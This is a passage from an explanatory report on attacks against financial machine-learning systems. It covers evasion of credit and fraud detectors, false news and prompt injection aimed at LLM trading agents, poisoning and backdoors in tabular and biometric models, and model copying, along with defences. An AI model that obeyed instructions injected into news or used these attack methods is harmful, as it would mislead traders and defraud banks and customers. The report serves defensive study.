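Overall accuracy can hide such a loss. One-step training raised the transformer's accuracy on clean data from 82.4% to 84.6% because the model approved more good loans, even though it also missed more defaults. If each good loan earned $800 and each default cost $6,000, as in the earlier example, the additional good loans in a test set would earn about $1.9 million and the additional defaults would cost about $5.5 million.

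Niewzwaag and colleagues repeated the study on a smaller set of loans from Prosper, another lending platform. They scored each model on how often it rated a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so guessing would score 50%. On clean data, the models scored about 70% for Prosper and 90% for Lending Club. The gap is wide enough that something in the prepared Lending Club data may reveal the outcome. DeepFool cut the neural network's score on Prosper from 69.8% to 54.5%. Models trained on gradient attacks again scored higher on attacked data than on clean data.

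### Learning from refused card payments

A thief with stolen cards can try again after a refusal, but may lose the use of a card each time. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack designed for this situation and divides the features of a payment into three groups. The thief can choose controllable features, such as the amount, and can see but not change known features, such as the card's brand. Unknown features include averages that the bank calculates from the cardholder's past payments.

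Earlier attacks on fraud detection assumed that the thief had put malicious software on the victim's device to watch past payments. FRAUD-RLA needs neither that history nor a set of sample payments. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. For each payment, the software takes in the features the thief knows and draws values for those the thief controls from a bell-shaped probability distribution. It gets a reward of 1 if the bank accepts the payment and 0 if it refuses, then adjusts the distribution to make values like the successful ones more likely. It also learns which values go together, since a large amount may look normal in a jewellery shop but odd in a bakery.

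The software has to balance trying new patterns against repeating those that already work, because experimenting for too long uses up the thief's cards and settling too early may mean missing a much better pattern.

Lunghi and colleagues tested FRAUD-RLA on simulated card payments, on about 250,000 real European payments from September 2013, and on purely artificial data. The targets were a neural network and a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each worked alongside a rule that rejected extreme values. The researchers compared FRAUD-RLA with mimicry attacks, which imitate a sample of genuine payments.

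The table shows average success rates over the first 300 and the first 4,000 attempts. For the simulated data, "payment details" means the attacker neither controlled nor knew the features calculated from customer and terminal history.

| Data and detector | Attacker controls | First 300 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, random forest | All features | 15% | 75% | 86% |
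| Simulated, random forest | Payment details | 24% | 28% | 26% |
| Simulated, neural network | All features | 72% | 89% | 90% |
| Simulated, neural network | Payment details | 80% | 97% | 33% |
| Real, random forest | A quarter of features | 46% | 64% | 34% |
| Real, neural network | A quarter of features | 88% | 96% | 26% |

Before the attack, the forest caught 82% of ordinary fraud in the simulated data and the network caught 81%, but the forest resisted the attack far better. An attacker who controlled only the payment details would lose about 228 cards in the first 300 attempts against the forest and about 60 against the network, if every refusal meant losing a card. On the easiest artificial data, both detectors classified ordinary cases almost perfectly, yet FRAUD-RLA succeeded 96% of the time against the network and 3% against the forest when it controlled a quarter of the features.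 A bank that compares detectors only on past fraud would miss this difference.

Oddly, the attack did better against the network on simulated data when it controlled fewer features. The attack may have learned faster because it had fewer values to choose.

The tests used real payment data but were unrealistic in several ways. To protect privacy, the publishers of the data had mathematically combined the original variables into new ones. Lunghi and colleagues chose at random which of these the attacker controlled, though a real thief could not set them individually. They also trained the detectors on equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine payments, and did not update them over the course of 4,000 frauds. The tests left out categorical data such as type of merchant, limits on how often a card can pay, and delays while staff review a case. The researchers conclude that FRAUD-RLA does not immediately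 threaten any real system.

### Making the inputs harder to falsify

The simplest defence is to verify what the applicant states. If the invented lender obtained income directly from employers, Anna's payslip would be useless, and the cheapest successful attack would cost $100 instead of $70, which Ben could still pay. If the lender also replaced current card use with the average over the past year, Ben would have to keep $2,500 off his card for twelve months, which would cost him about $1,200. But verification slows down honest applicants, so a lender may want to reserve it for large loans and cases where one unverified item decides the outcome.

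Lunghi and colleagues are studying detectors that learn mainly from features the attacker cannot control or does not know. A fraud model might give more weight to the cardholder's history and less to the payment amount. But a thief who cannot change a card's history may be able to choose among stolen cards. A loan model that ignores income loses useful information, which hurts applicants who have little else to show a lender. Niewzwaag and colleagues cite a Federal Reserve figure that about 11% of US adults have no credit record or too little of one for a score.

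Consistency rules catch applications in which one figure was changed without updating the others that depend on it. A borrower who earns $4,000 a month and pays $800 of it towards debts has a debt ratio of 20%. If they state an income of $5,250, the ratio has to fall to about 15%. The Lending Club attacks could alter income and the ratio separately, so a lender that calculated the ratio itself would rule out many of the altered applications.

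Rules that are too strict reject honest customers. The rule in the FRAUD-RLA tests refused the most extreme 10% of values. Applied to five independent features, such a rule would stop 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% of genuine payments. A careful attacker can also obey the rules. In a doctoral thesis written in collaboration with the bank BGL BNP Paribas, Simonetto developed three algorithms whose altered inputs all satisfy such constraints, then used attacks of this kind, together with synthetic data, to train more robust models.

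Adversarial training of credit and fraud models requires many thousands of realistic attacks. Kireev and colleagues found that a proper search can take seconds for each one, which is far too slow for training. They therefore let the attack use impossible intermediate values, such as a device that is half Android and half iPhone, so that projected gradient descent can find a harmful change quickly. As a result, the model trains against a somewhat stronger attacker than any real one.

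Adversarial training can also vary the attacker's assumed budget with the amount at stake. Assuming the same budget for every case can leave a model weaker where an attack would be most profitable. A lender using this approach would train its model to withstand much more expensive manipulation on a $50,000 loan than on a $1,000 one. It could then use *TabularBench*, a public benchmark that combines gradient and search attacks and includes seven ways of hardening a model, to compare the result with other defences.

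## False news and false market signals aimed at trading systems

On 23 April 2013, a group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press news agency and posted a false report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Within three minutes, the companies in the S&P 500 share index lost an estimated $136 billion in value, as Wang and Saxena recount in *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026). Programs that traded on headlines probably contributed to the fall, but human traders could also read the tweet, and Wang and Saxena know of no published estimate of how many such programs took part.

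Some newer trading software relies much more on text. In a trading agent, a large language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) uses prices and news to decide whether to buy, sell or hold. In 2026 the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect such agents to their accounts. Anyone who can post online may be able to write part of a trading agent's input, whereas a loan applicant can falsify only a few items on a form.

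### Attacks on the model and attacks on the market

An attacker can publish false evidence, such as an invented report that regulators are investigating a company. A trading agent is supposed to act on news, so the attacker needs no technical trick to mislead it.

In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that a trading model reads, such as an instruction in a social media post to ignore its rules and buy a stock. The model should treat the post only as information about the stock, but a language model receives its instructions and its information as one stream of text, so it may follow the attacker's instructions too.

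Spoofing means placing orders on an exchange while intending to cancel them. Suppose a stock trades at $50 and a trader wants to buy it for less. The trader places large sell orders slightly above $50. Other participants mistake these orders for a wave of selling and lower their prices. The trader then buys at $49.90 and cancels the sell orders.

Prompt injection targets the model, since a human analyst would ignore the hidden line, while spoofing is an attack on the market because every participant sees the false orders. False news can mislead both people and models, but it moves the market only if enough of them trade on it. When a model trades on false news, the attack is a simple form of evasion, like the borrower's overstated income.

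Traders can also use deceptive orders to attack a model that predicts prices from the orders on an exchange. In *Adversarial trading*, Miot (2021) used a simulated market to show that a trader can create adversarial examples by trading, at the expense of some other participants. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) describes an attacker who can steer a trading program's actions by slightly altering the price data on its way to the program. This attack targets only the model and leaves the prices on the exchange correct.

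### Invented news against hidden instructions

For *Fake News, Real Crashes*, published in October 2026, Wang and Saxena built a simple trading agent around OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. For each decision, the agent received a stock's price and technical indicators, its own current holding and available cash, and some news. It returned an action, a number of shares and the prices at which to close the position. The attacker could only post text in public and knew nothing about the model.

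The researchers collected about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the action or the number of shares from the agent's baseline decision, which it made without the attack. In 150 repeat runs without an attack, the decision never changed, so chance variation cannot explain the results. The main comparison used 3,750 runs with invented information and 3,000 with prompt injection:

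| Text added to the news | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| One invented fact | 79.1% |
| Invented technical indicators | 64.8% |
| One claim attributed to several sources | 61.6% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| A vague claim about market mood | 50.7% |
| **All invented information** | **61.7%** |
| **All prompt injection** | **13.8%** |

Wang and Saxena attribute the gap to the agent's instructions to trade on news, since an invented report fits those instructions and an order to abandon them conflicts with them. However, a quarter of the prompt injections were designed to misuse tools that this agent did not have. Without those, the rate is 16.2%. The researchers also used a fixed set of texts without optimising them, so a more skilled attacker might do better with either method.

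Counting any changed decision as a success sets a lower bar than requiring a particular trade. An attack meant to make the agent sell counts even if the agent only cancels a purchase. In a separate test that imitated 22 kinds of event, such as takeover rumours and poor earnings, 87% of the changed decisions matched the intended direction. For vague stories about market mood, the figure was 52%.

### Credibility cues and the agent's position

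Two of the invented reports changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every run. Removing either the named source or the signs of urgency from one of them lowered its success rate from 100% to 0%, although the claim stayed the same. Adding a warning that the news was unconfirmed cut success by 60% to 80%.

This suggests that the agent responded to the form of a report as well as its content, but the evidence is thin because the researchers tested each wording on a single stock, with five runs. By contrast, in an experiment they had published a month earlier, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a false report of an official investigation led three newer models to sell in 77% to 100% of cases, even though it named no source. An operator therefore cannot rely on an agent to disregard unsourced news.

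The effect of an attack also depended on what the agent would otherwise have done. Invented indicators changed 91% of hold decisions but only 12% of buy decisions, perhaps because the real indicators already supported buying. A single invented fact changed 69% of hold decisions and 100% of buy decisions. These figures compare ten stocks with five others, so differences between the companies may explain part of the gap. The average attack success rate ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon.

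A smaller test recorded no successful attacks when the agent already owned the stock. The agent would have sold without the attack, so bad news could not change its decision, and the result does not show that owning the stock protected the agent. Average attack success was 70% with an aggressive trading setting and 28% with a cautious one, but the cautious setting gave no consistent protection on the two stocks that the agent would otherwise have bought.

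### Larger models and groups of agents

Wang and Saxena repeated five of the strongest attacks on two larger OpenAI models, using five stocks and three runs for each combination:

| Attack | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One invented fact | 100% | 93% | 43% |
| Market mood | 53% | 33% | 40% |
| Invented indicators | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Several sources | 53% | 0% | 40% |
| All five attacks | 65.3% | 44.0% | 45.0% |

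GPT-4o resisted invented indicators, which contradicted the real ones in its input, but it had nothing to check an invented event against. GPT-5 resisted the invented facts on the two stocks it would otherwise have held, but not on the other three. Every attack type except invented facts had only 15 runs per model, so GPT-5's odd weakness to invented indicators may not generalize.

In most tests, the researchers explicitly marked the added text as adversarial. When they presented 12 of the strongest attacks on three stocks as ordinary headlines instead, the success rate against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0% to 46%. The rate reached 60% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, 70% for GPT-4.1-mini and 72% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Labeling the attacks in a safety test can therefore make a vulnerable model look immune. All three companies now have newer models, which may respond differently.

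Some trading systems divide the work among several agents. Wang and Saxena tested three arrangements on eight stocks. The table compares each group's decisions under attack with its own decisions without one, except for the single agent, which serves as a reference:

| Arrangement | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% |
| Three analysts debate, then a trader decides | 83.5% |
| A news analyst reports to a risk reviewer, then a trader decides | 31% |
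| Three analysts report to a coordinator, then a trader decides | 9.5% |

In the debate, the analysts repeated the false claim to one another until it looked like a consensus. In the coordinated group, the coordinator combined the analysts' separate assessments into a cautious summary, and the trader usually did not act on it. But such caution may also cause a system to miss true news. Without an attack, the coordinated group traded only one of the eight stocks, so the test shows little about how many good trades the caution would prevent.

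### Other experiments and the effect on returns

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) surveys research on trading agents, including several other attacks. The attacks differ in what the attacker can do and in what counts as success, so their percentages cannot be used to rank them.

Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, attacked a team of agents trading Bitcoin and four technology stocks over 61 days. They counted an attack as successful only if the team made the exact decision the attacker wanted. False news succeeded 19% to 22% of the time and hidden instructions 24% to 30%, a difference that could be due to chance. The large advantage of false news in the October study may therefore be specific to the agent and attacks used in that study. An attacker who could write directly into the input of the team's risk manager, which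 made the final decision, succeeded at least 95% of the time.

In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used software that rewrote genuine Bitcoin news and learned from the trading agent's reactions. Over 60 days, it changed 16 of the agent's decisions (26.67%). The method also altered the agent's instructions to encourage biases such as overconfidence, which an attacker who can only post online could not do. Liu and colleagues also report that 69% of the news items the agent retrieved were false. The survey wrongly describes this as the share of false items that reached the agent.

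An attack can change a system's trades without losing it money, because the result also depends on how the market moves. In Liu and colleagues' test, the agent earned 23.50% without the attack and 22.27% with it, while three rival attacks raised its return to between 39.86% and 52.73%. In Na and colleagues' test, the typical successful attack on the risk manager did not change the portfolio's final value. Wang and Saxena ran repeated attacks on six stocks over two months. With false good news, an account that started with $10,000 ended with an average of $1,309 more than it would have without the attack, mostly because one stock rose sharply. The false news also exposed the account to larger temporary losses.

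Other tests found larger losses. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) had agents trade about 100 Nasdaq stocks using a month of historical prices. An agent that chose its own analysis steps earned 11.59% with genuine news and 5.26% with false news. An agent with a fixed procedure earned 5.83% with false news and had much smaller swings. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the procedure, but they did not test that agent with genuine news, and it kept only 27% of its money invested. Ren and colleagues also describe an attack that used lookalike letters and hidden text to alter headlines on a single day. It lowered annual returns by an average of 3.67 percentage points and by up to 17.70 points.

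An attacker can profit from false news by trading before others react. In another experiment in the survey, a trading program that controlled posts on a simulated social network learned to manipulate a rival that traded on sentiment. The manipulation raised the program's profit by about 50%.

### One false item and many agents

If thousands of agents use similar models and the same news, one false item might make them all sell at once. In October, Wang and Saxena inferred this without testing it, because the same attacks worked on models from different companies. In their September paper, they measured the decisions of three newer models and then simulated a market in which many agents followed those decisions.

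Each model managed 300 shares and received either no news or a false report of an investigation. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna sold in 77% of the cases where it received the report, while deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash always sold. They nearly always sold the entire holding.

The researchers also showed the models four real hoaxes, including the AP tweet with "the President" in place of Obama's name. DeepSeek sold in 99% of cases and Gemini in 96%, while Luna almost always held and usually answered that the report needed confirmation. With Obama's name restored, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. A test that uses famous hoaxes may therefore measure a model's memory rather than its ability to judge a new hoax.

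In the simulated market, a stock was worth $100 and each agent made a decision every four minutes. When the agents followed DeepSeek's decisions, the false report caused the price to fall by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 92% of runs with 200, and every run with 300 or more. With 400 agents, which together owned 120,000 shares, the price fell by 9.6% on average. It fell by only 2.6% when a single seller sold the same number of shares over ten minutes. Much of the fall therefore came from the agents' speed, since they sold within four minutes, faster than buyers who knew the stock's value could absorb the shares.

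Timing made a large difference. When each agent had its own interval of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, though 600 still caused one in 97%. Splitting each sale into four orders prevented a crash with 200 agents but not with 400.

Wang and Saxena estimate that 1,500 agents could crash a market five times as deep. That is about 1% of the more than 150,000 agent-run accounts that Robinhood had reported by September 2026. But every simulated agent holds $30,000 of the same stock. For the comparison to hold, 1,500 customers would need to own a combined $45 million of one company's stock, and their agents would all need to see the false report and react the same way. Nobody has shown that real accounts are this concentrated.

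Evidence on whether agents copy one another is mixed. Ren and colleagues cite Federal Reserve experiments in which agents followed the crowd less than people did, and another study in which models largely copied analysts' ratings, even false ones. None of the studies they reviewed measured herding among agents in a live market. Researchers have measured the decisions of individual models and crashes in simulated markets, but have only inferred that a real market could crash this way.

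### Checking where news comes from

A filter that examines only the text of a report has little evidence of whether it is true, because a false report of an arrest can contain the same words as a true one. A provenance check examines where the report came from. For example, an agent might act on a company announcement only if it can find the matching document in the US regulator's filing system. But a confirmed source can still be wrong, and hackers can post false reports from a genuine account. Wang and Saxena note that all four of the hoaxes they discuss, including the AP tweet, would probably have passed a check of the source's name.

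Cross-checking requires a second, independent outlet to confirm the report. In the simulation this prevented the crash, but only because the researchers assumed that no second source would confirm the false report. When they assumed that the check failed for half of the 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs. Real outlets often copy one another, and one attacker can post the same claim from several accounts. Waiting for confirmation also delays the response to true news.

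An agent can also compare news with past prices. Liu and colleagues gave their agent a summary of recent price movements and of what had followed similar patterns before. The number of changed decisions fell from 16 (26.67%) to 11 (18.33%). The comparison can expose a story that clashes with the market's recent behaviour, but news of a sudden real event may clash with it too.

### Limits outside the model

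A position limit reduces the damage when a false report gets through. In the October study, a single false report led an agent with $20,000 to spend about $16,000. If the broker's software had limited trades based on one unconfirmed report to 10% of the available money, the agent could have spent only $2,000. The limit must be enforced outside the language model, where text in the news cannot change it.

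The same separation helps against prompt injection. Ren and colleagues describe a design in which the agent can only propose a trade, and ordinary software checks permissions and approvals before releasing it. This design blocked all 36 attempts to trigger an unauthorised action and approved all eight legitimate requests. An agent that could trade directly let all 36 attempts through, and an agent that was only told the rules in its prompt let 20 through.

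Wang and Saxena also tested two automatic limits in their simulated market. One froze new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall. With 400 DeepSeek agents, it reduced the average fall after the false report from 9.6% to 1.1%. The other stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3%, which reduced the fall to 3.6%. A stop-loss order, which sells automatically at a set loss, made the fall much worse because each round of sales triggered the next. In 400 of 450 simulated shocks, the price fell by more than half.

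The freeze also halted agents unnecessarily, on average 0.6 times for the DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times for the Gemini agents in an hour without any shock. A simulated version of the trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks never took effect after the false report, because it compares the price with the average of the previous five minutes, and that average fell along with the price.

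None of the seven published research agents whose code Wang and Saxena examined enforced a loss or position limit outside the model, although rules for conventional trading programs already require limits of this kind. The agents were prototypes that could not place real orders, so the finding is weak evidence about the controls at brokers.

### Records that let a firm trace a false report

A decision record can show which trades an attack affected, though it does not stop the attack. In a hypothetical example from Ren and colleagues, an altered headline reaches an agent on day 1, and the agent stores the belief that a company's prospects are good. It buys shares on days 3 and 5, and a loss on day 9 prompts a review. If the firm recorded the source of each item and the stored beliefs behind each order, the reviewer can trace the loss to the headline and then find both purchases. A review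 that starts only after a loss would miss many attacks, because some of the decisions they change break even or make money.

For each order, they recommend recording the time and source of every input, the model's version and settings, the agent's stated reasons, the link between the order and its authorisation, and any human approval. None of the studies they reviewed recorded all of these. The agent's explanation is the least reliable part of the record, because a model's stated reasons for a trade can be wrong. The firm should therefore check the rest of the record against its broker's statements and store it where the agent cannot change it. A different answer on a second run does not prove that someone tampered with the first, because in one study leading models gave the same answer to identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time.

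## Corrupted training data and copied models

A false record in a model's training data can affect every decision the model makes until someone retrains it, whereas false news misleads a trading agent when the agent reads it. An attacker who poisons the training data may want to make the model worse in general, or shift the boundary between accepted and refused cases so that one kind of fraud gets through. The attacker may also want to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model handles all other inputs normally.

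### How much false data an attack needs

Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, compared the general damage from corrupted labels with backdoors on two models that read 2,000 labelled examples before making predictions. The models had to separate harmless network traffic from attacks. With 5% of the labels corrupted, both still classified at least 99% of cases correctly. At 20%, one model's accuracy fell to 88% and the other's stayed at 99%. Ten false examples were enough to create a backdoor that let attack traffic carrying a trigger pass as harmless 96% of the time on one model and 99.7% on the other. But the trigger set some values ten standard deviations above average, which a simple check for extreme values would catch.

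Wrong labels can do far more damage on harder tasks. Zeng and colleagues cite a test on insurance claims in which flipping 5% of the labels cut the share of frauds detected from 88% to 47%.

Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, made the trigger less conspicuous by setting three features to their most common values, in a combination that no genuine record contained. With at most 3% of the training data poisoned, the backdoor worked nearly every time in most tests, including those on a public dataset of 589,000 loans, and ordinary accuracy hardly changed. But 3% of that dataset is almost 18,000 loans, far more than a few dishonest applicants could submit. The researchers assume the attacker controls a source of data or trains the model on the lender's behalf.

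The best defence the researchers tried examines the network's internal response to each training record and flags outliers. It separated most poisoned records from clean ones, but mostly failed when the researchers chose trigger values typical of the class they wanted the model to predict. It also requires access to the training data, which a dishonest contractor would not hand over.

### Frauds recorded as genuine payments

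A bank often learns of a fraud only when the cardholder complains, and otherwise records the payment as genuine. Suppose a bank blocks a type of payment once it estimates that at least 5% of such payments are fraudulent. People start buying game credits from unfamiliar phones, and the bank accepts all 1,000 of these payments in the first month. Eighty are fraudulent, but cardholders report only 30 because the amounts are small. The bank's model, retrained on these records, estimates the fraud rate at 3% instead of 8%, so the bank continues to accept the payments.

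If every payment were labeled correctly, thieves could hide at most 48 frauds a month among the 920 genuine payments before the recorded fraud rate reached 5%. If cardholders reported only three frauds in eight, thieves could commit 141.

Thieves who keep the amounts small so that the model will learn to accept such payments are carrying out a poisoning attack. If they keep the amounts small only to avoid complaints, they still commit fraud, but the false labels are a side effect. If the bank's own staff mislabel the payments by mistake, there is no attack, because an adversarial attack must be deliberate. The model learns the same error in all three cases, and correct labels would fix it.

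*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) considers it extremely hard to poison a live fraud model, because the training data are not online and even many fraudsters working in parallel could add only a tiny share of a bank's payments. This is a strong objection to attacks meant to damage the model generally, since criminals would need 50,000 false payments a day to corrupt 5% of a million. It is weaker for attacks on a narrow type of payment, where 50 unreported frauds were enough in the example.

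Slow poisoning may also be hard to notice. Zeng and colleagues describe a test on artificial data in which the attacker added a few false records before each retraining. The model misclassified 0.73% of cases after ten rounds and 30% after fifteen.

### A stored face that drifts towards someone else

Because faces change with age, beards and glasses, some recognition systems add each accepted selfie to the stored template. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) studies an attacker who has one photo of the victim and occasional access to the victim's phone. The attacker wears glasses with a pattern calculated to make their face just similar enough to the victim's for the phone to accept and store it. Each stored fake shifts the template, so the next one can look more like the attacker.

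In a simplified version with one dimension, the phone has ten photos of its owner at position 0 and accepts any face within 1 of the average. The attacker's own face is at 1.3.

| Fake | Position | New average | Furthest face accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1.09 |
| Second | 1.09 | 0.17 | 1.17 |
| Third | 1.17 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Fourth | 1.25 | 0.32 | 1.32 |

After the fourth fake, the attacker can log in without the glasses. The owner can still log in, so they have no reason to suspect anything.

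Lovisotto and colleagues simulated the attack on 1,000 pairs of people, using photos and three recognisers. They counted it as successful when the system accepted at least half of the attacker's photos without glasses. The result depended on whether the system compared a new face with the average of the stored photos or with the closest one:

| System compares with | After 1 fake | After 3 fakes | After 10 fakes |
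|---|---|---|---|
| Average stored photo | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| Closest stored photo | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |

These attackers had a copy of the recogniser. Attackers who had to practise on a different recogniser succeeded in only about 15% of cases after ten attempts. They failed mostly because the system rejected their fakes.

The fakes all pull the template in the same direction, towards the attacker, so the researchers' detector compares the directions of successive changes. It caught over 99% of attacks no later than the second fake. It also wrongly flagged 5% to 8% of genuine changes, and 11% to 15% when the owner had put on glasses. After a false alarm, the system can discard the change without locking anyone out, but the template may then become outdated.

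The detector has to compare two changes, so it may catch the attack too late in a system that uses the closest photo, where one fake is often enough. In the test, the fakes also came one right after another, but on a real phone the owner's logins would come between them. Requiring a PIN before each update would stop an attacker who does not know it, but would add a step for the owner. The researchers did not attack a real phone, whose liveness check might reject the glasses.

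Poisoning can also make a biometric system less useful to its owner. *Comprehensive Survey* (2023), a review of biometric authentication, cites an attack that reduced the performance of self-updating fingerprint systems by 42.86%.

### Banks that train one model together

A criminal group may spread its payments over several banks, each of which sees only part of the pattern. Federated learning lets the banks train one model together without sharing customer records. A central server sends every bank the same model, each bank calculates from its own records how the weights should change, and the server averages these updates. Because the server has no access to the records, it cannot check whether an update was calculated from genuine ones.

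Suppose four honest banks propose to change a weight by 0.6, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4, an average of 1. A fifth bank, which criminals control, sends −10. The average of all five is −1.2, so one bank has reversed the direction of the change. Robust averaging limits this influence. For example, the server can discard the highest and lowest values and average the rest, which gives about 0.87.

The criminals can get the same 0.87 in every round by sending 0.6, which looks like an honest update. Zeng and colleagues describe an attack that pushes the model slightly in one fixed direction each time. It reduced models to random guessing despite this kind of averaging. Robust averaging can also suppress useful updates from honest banks. The bank that sent 1.4 lost its influence, although it may have been the only one to see a new kind of fraud.

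Banks may also train models with companies that hold different information about the same customers. *Universal Adversarial Backdoor Attacks to Fool Vertical Federated Learning in Cloud-Edge Collaboration* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) studies a credit model trained by a bank and a dishonest lending platform. The platform does not know who defaulted, but during training it must receive a gradient for each customer, which indicates how the platform's contribution should change. Defaults are much rarer than repayments, and their gradients differ enough for the platform to guess some of the outcomes.

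The platform then calculates a single change to its own data that pushes the prediction towards approval, and applies it during training. Later it can apply the same change to a bad applicant's data to get the loan approved. On two credit datasets, one of them from Lending Club, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in various tests and 100% of the time in some, without harming the model's ordinary performance. Only a dishonest participant in the training could carry it out, not an ordinary borrower. The experiment involved one bank and one platform, so it does not show how well a backdoor would work among several banks with different customers.

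### Copying a model from its answers

Model extraction is easiest when the model is simple. The invented lender described earlier used the formula z = −2.1 − 0.4 × income + 2 × card use + 0.5 × late payments. If its website shows the exact estimated risk p, an attacker can recover z = ln(p / (1 − p)) and needs only four queries to find the four numbers:

| Income (thousands) | Card use | Late payments | Risk shown | z | What the attacker learns |
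|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.9% | −2.1 | Starting value: −2.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 7.6% | −2.5 | Weight of income: −0.4 |
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 47.5% | −0.1 | Weight of card use: 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 16.8% | −1.6 | Weight of late payments: 0.5 |

More complicated models take more queries to copy. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained a decision tree on German credit data, put it on a commercial service, and copied it with 1,150 queries in under eleven minutes. The copy gave the same answer as the original on every input they tested. When a service returned only the decision and no score, their attacks on some other kinds of model needed up to 100 times as many queries.

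Explaining a model's decisions can make the model easier to copy. A counterfactual explanation tells a refused applicant what would have led to approval, such as card use of 55% instead of 80%. This gives an attacker a second data point, on the other side of the decision boundary. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, used data on Taiwanese credit card customers. A copy made from 1,000 queries and their explanations agreed with the original about 98% of the time, compared with 88.5% for a copy made from 4,948 queries without explanations. The 88.5% may overstate how much the second copy learned. About 78% of customers did not default, and this copy predicted the true outcome 77.9% of the time, so it may have done little more than predict that everyone would repay.

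Other explanations reveal less about the model. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations that rank the most important features and give a range for each, such as an income between $3,000 and $4,500. The ranges helped the attacker, but on average the ranking did not. The ranges came from quartiles of the background data, and an attacker could estimate those quartiles from similar data, so withholding the ranges gave little protection against attackers with 100 to 1,000 queries who could see the model's probabilities. None of the six datasets concerned credit. By contrast, *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks through explanations, notes that a single gradient explanation can reveal the weights of a linear model.

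A thief with a copy of a fraud model can test thousands of payments offline and risk stolen cards only on those the copy accepts. Making the copy is difficult, because if it took 1,150 real payments and the bank refused half, the thief would lose 575 cards. The thief could instead train a substitute on other data. *FRAUDability* (2023) assumes that an attacker can collect such data from a similar shop or platform, while Lunghi and colleagues consider this extremely hard because labelled fraud data are scarce. There appears to be no published experiment in which researchers copied a credit or fraud model that a bank or lender was using.

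### Recovering information about a person

Model inversion uses a model's output to recover information about a person. Suppose an attacker has copied the invented lender's model and knows that a customer earns $4,000, uses 80% of their card limit and has an estimated risk of 16.8%. That risk corresponds to z = −1.6. The model's constant, income and card use add up to −2.1 − 1.6 + 1.6 = −2.1. The remaining 0.5 must come from one late payment, so the attacker has learned part of the customer's credit history from a single score.

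Face templates can leak even when the system gives no scores. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2026) shows how to rebuild templates from acceptances and refusals alone and turn them into face images that passed the system more than 98% of the time. The attacker must be able to inject many made-up templates. Each yes or no carries at most one bit, so learning just the signs of 512 unrelated numbers takes at least 512 answers. NIST's cap of 50 or 100 consecutive failed logins would therefore obstruct the attack unless the attacker could reset the count.

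### What the defences cost

A provenance record states where each training example came from and who labelled it. If a bank discovers that a supplier sent poisoned data, it can remove that supplier's examples and retrain. The bank has to store the provenance records and pay for the retraining, and it cannot tell from the records which supplier is dishonest. Checking that the examples are genuine and correctly labelled may help more. When Nassiri and colleagues let an attacker choose among genuine, correctly labelled examples but not alter them, accuracy did not fall systematically, even when the attacker chose a fifth of the examples.

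Delaying labels gives cardholders more time to report fraud. If waiting three months raised reports in the game-credit example from 30 to 60, the estimated fraud rate would reach 6% and the bank would block the payments. During those three months, thieves could commit another 240 frauds at the same monthly rate. The bank could instead call the cardholders behind 200 of the first 1,000 payments. It would expect to find 16 frauds, which gives the correct rate of 8% without the wait, but it would need staff for the calls and would disturb 184 customers whose payments were legitimate.

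Query limits slow down model copying. They work best where each query requires a real loan application or a stolen card, and less well on a free quotation tool that accepts made-up details. Aïvodji and colleagues point out that monitoring is unlikely to detect an attacker who needs few queries and spreads them over several accounts. Strict limits also hinder honest customers comparing loans, and hiding scores and explanations makes it harder for these customers to understand a refusal.

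Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the result. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one record, a training method M satisfies it when, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but requires more noise. With ε = 0.1, one record can raise the probability of any result by at most 10.5%. With 50 poisoned records, the limit rises to a factor of e⁵, or about 148, which barely restricts an attacker. The method therefore protects an individual's privacy much better than it prevents poisoning. It also does not stop extraction, since an attacker can copy a noisy model as well as any other.

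The noise also hides rare frauds. A standard way to publish a count with ε = 0.1 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14. That would moderately change a count of 80 frauds among 1,000 payments but swamp a count of 4 among 50, even though the fraud rate is the same.

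## Whether more robust models are the right answer

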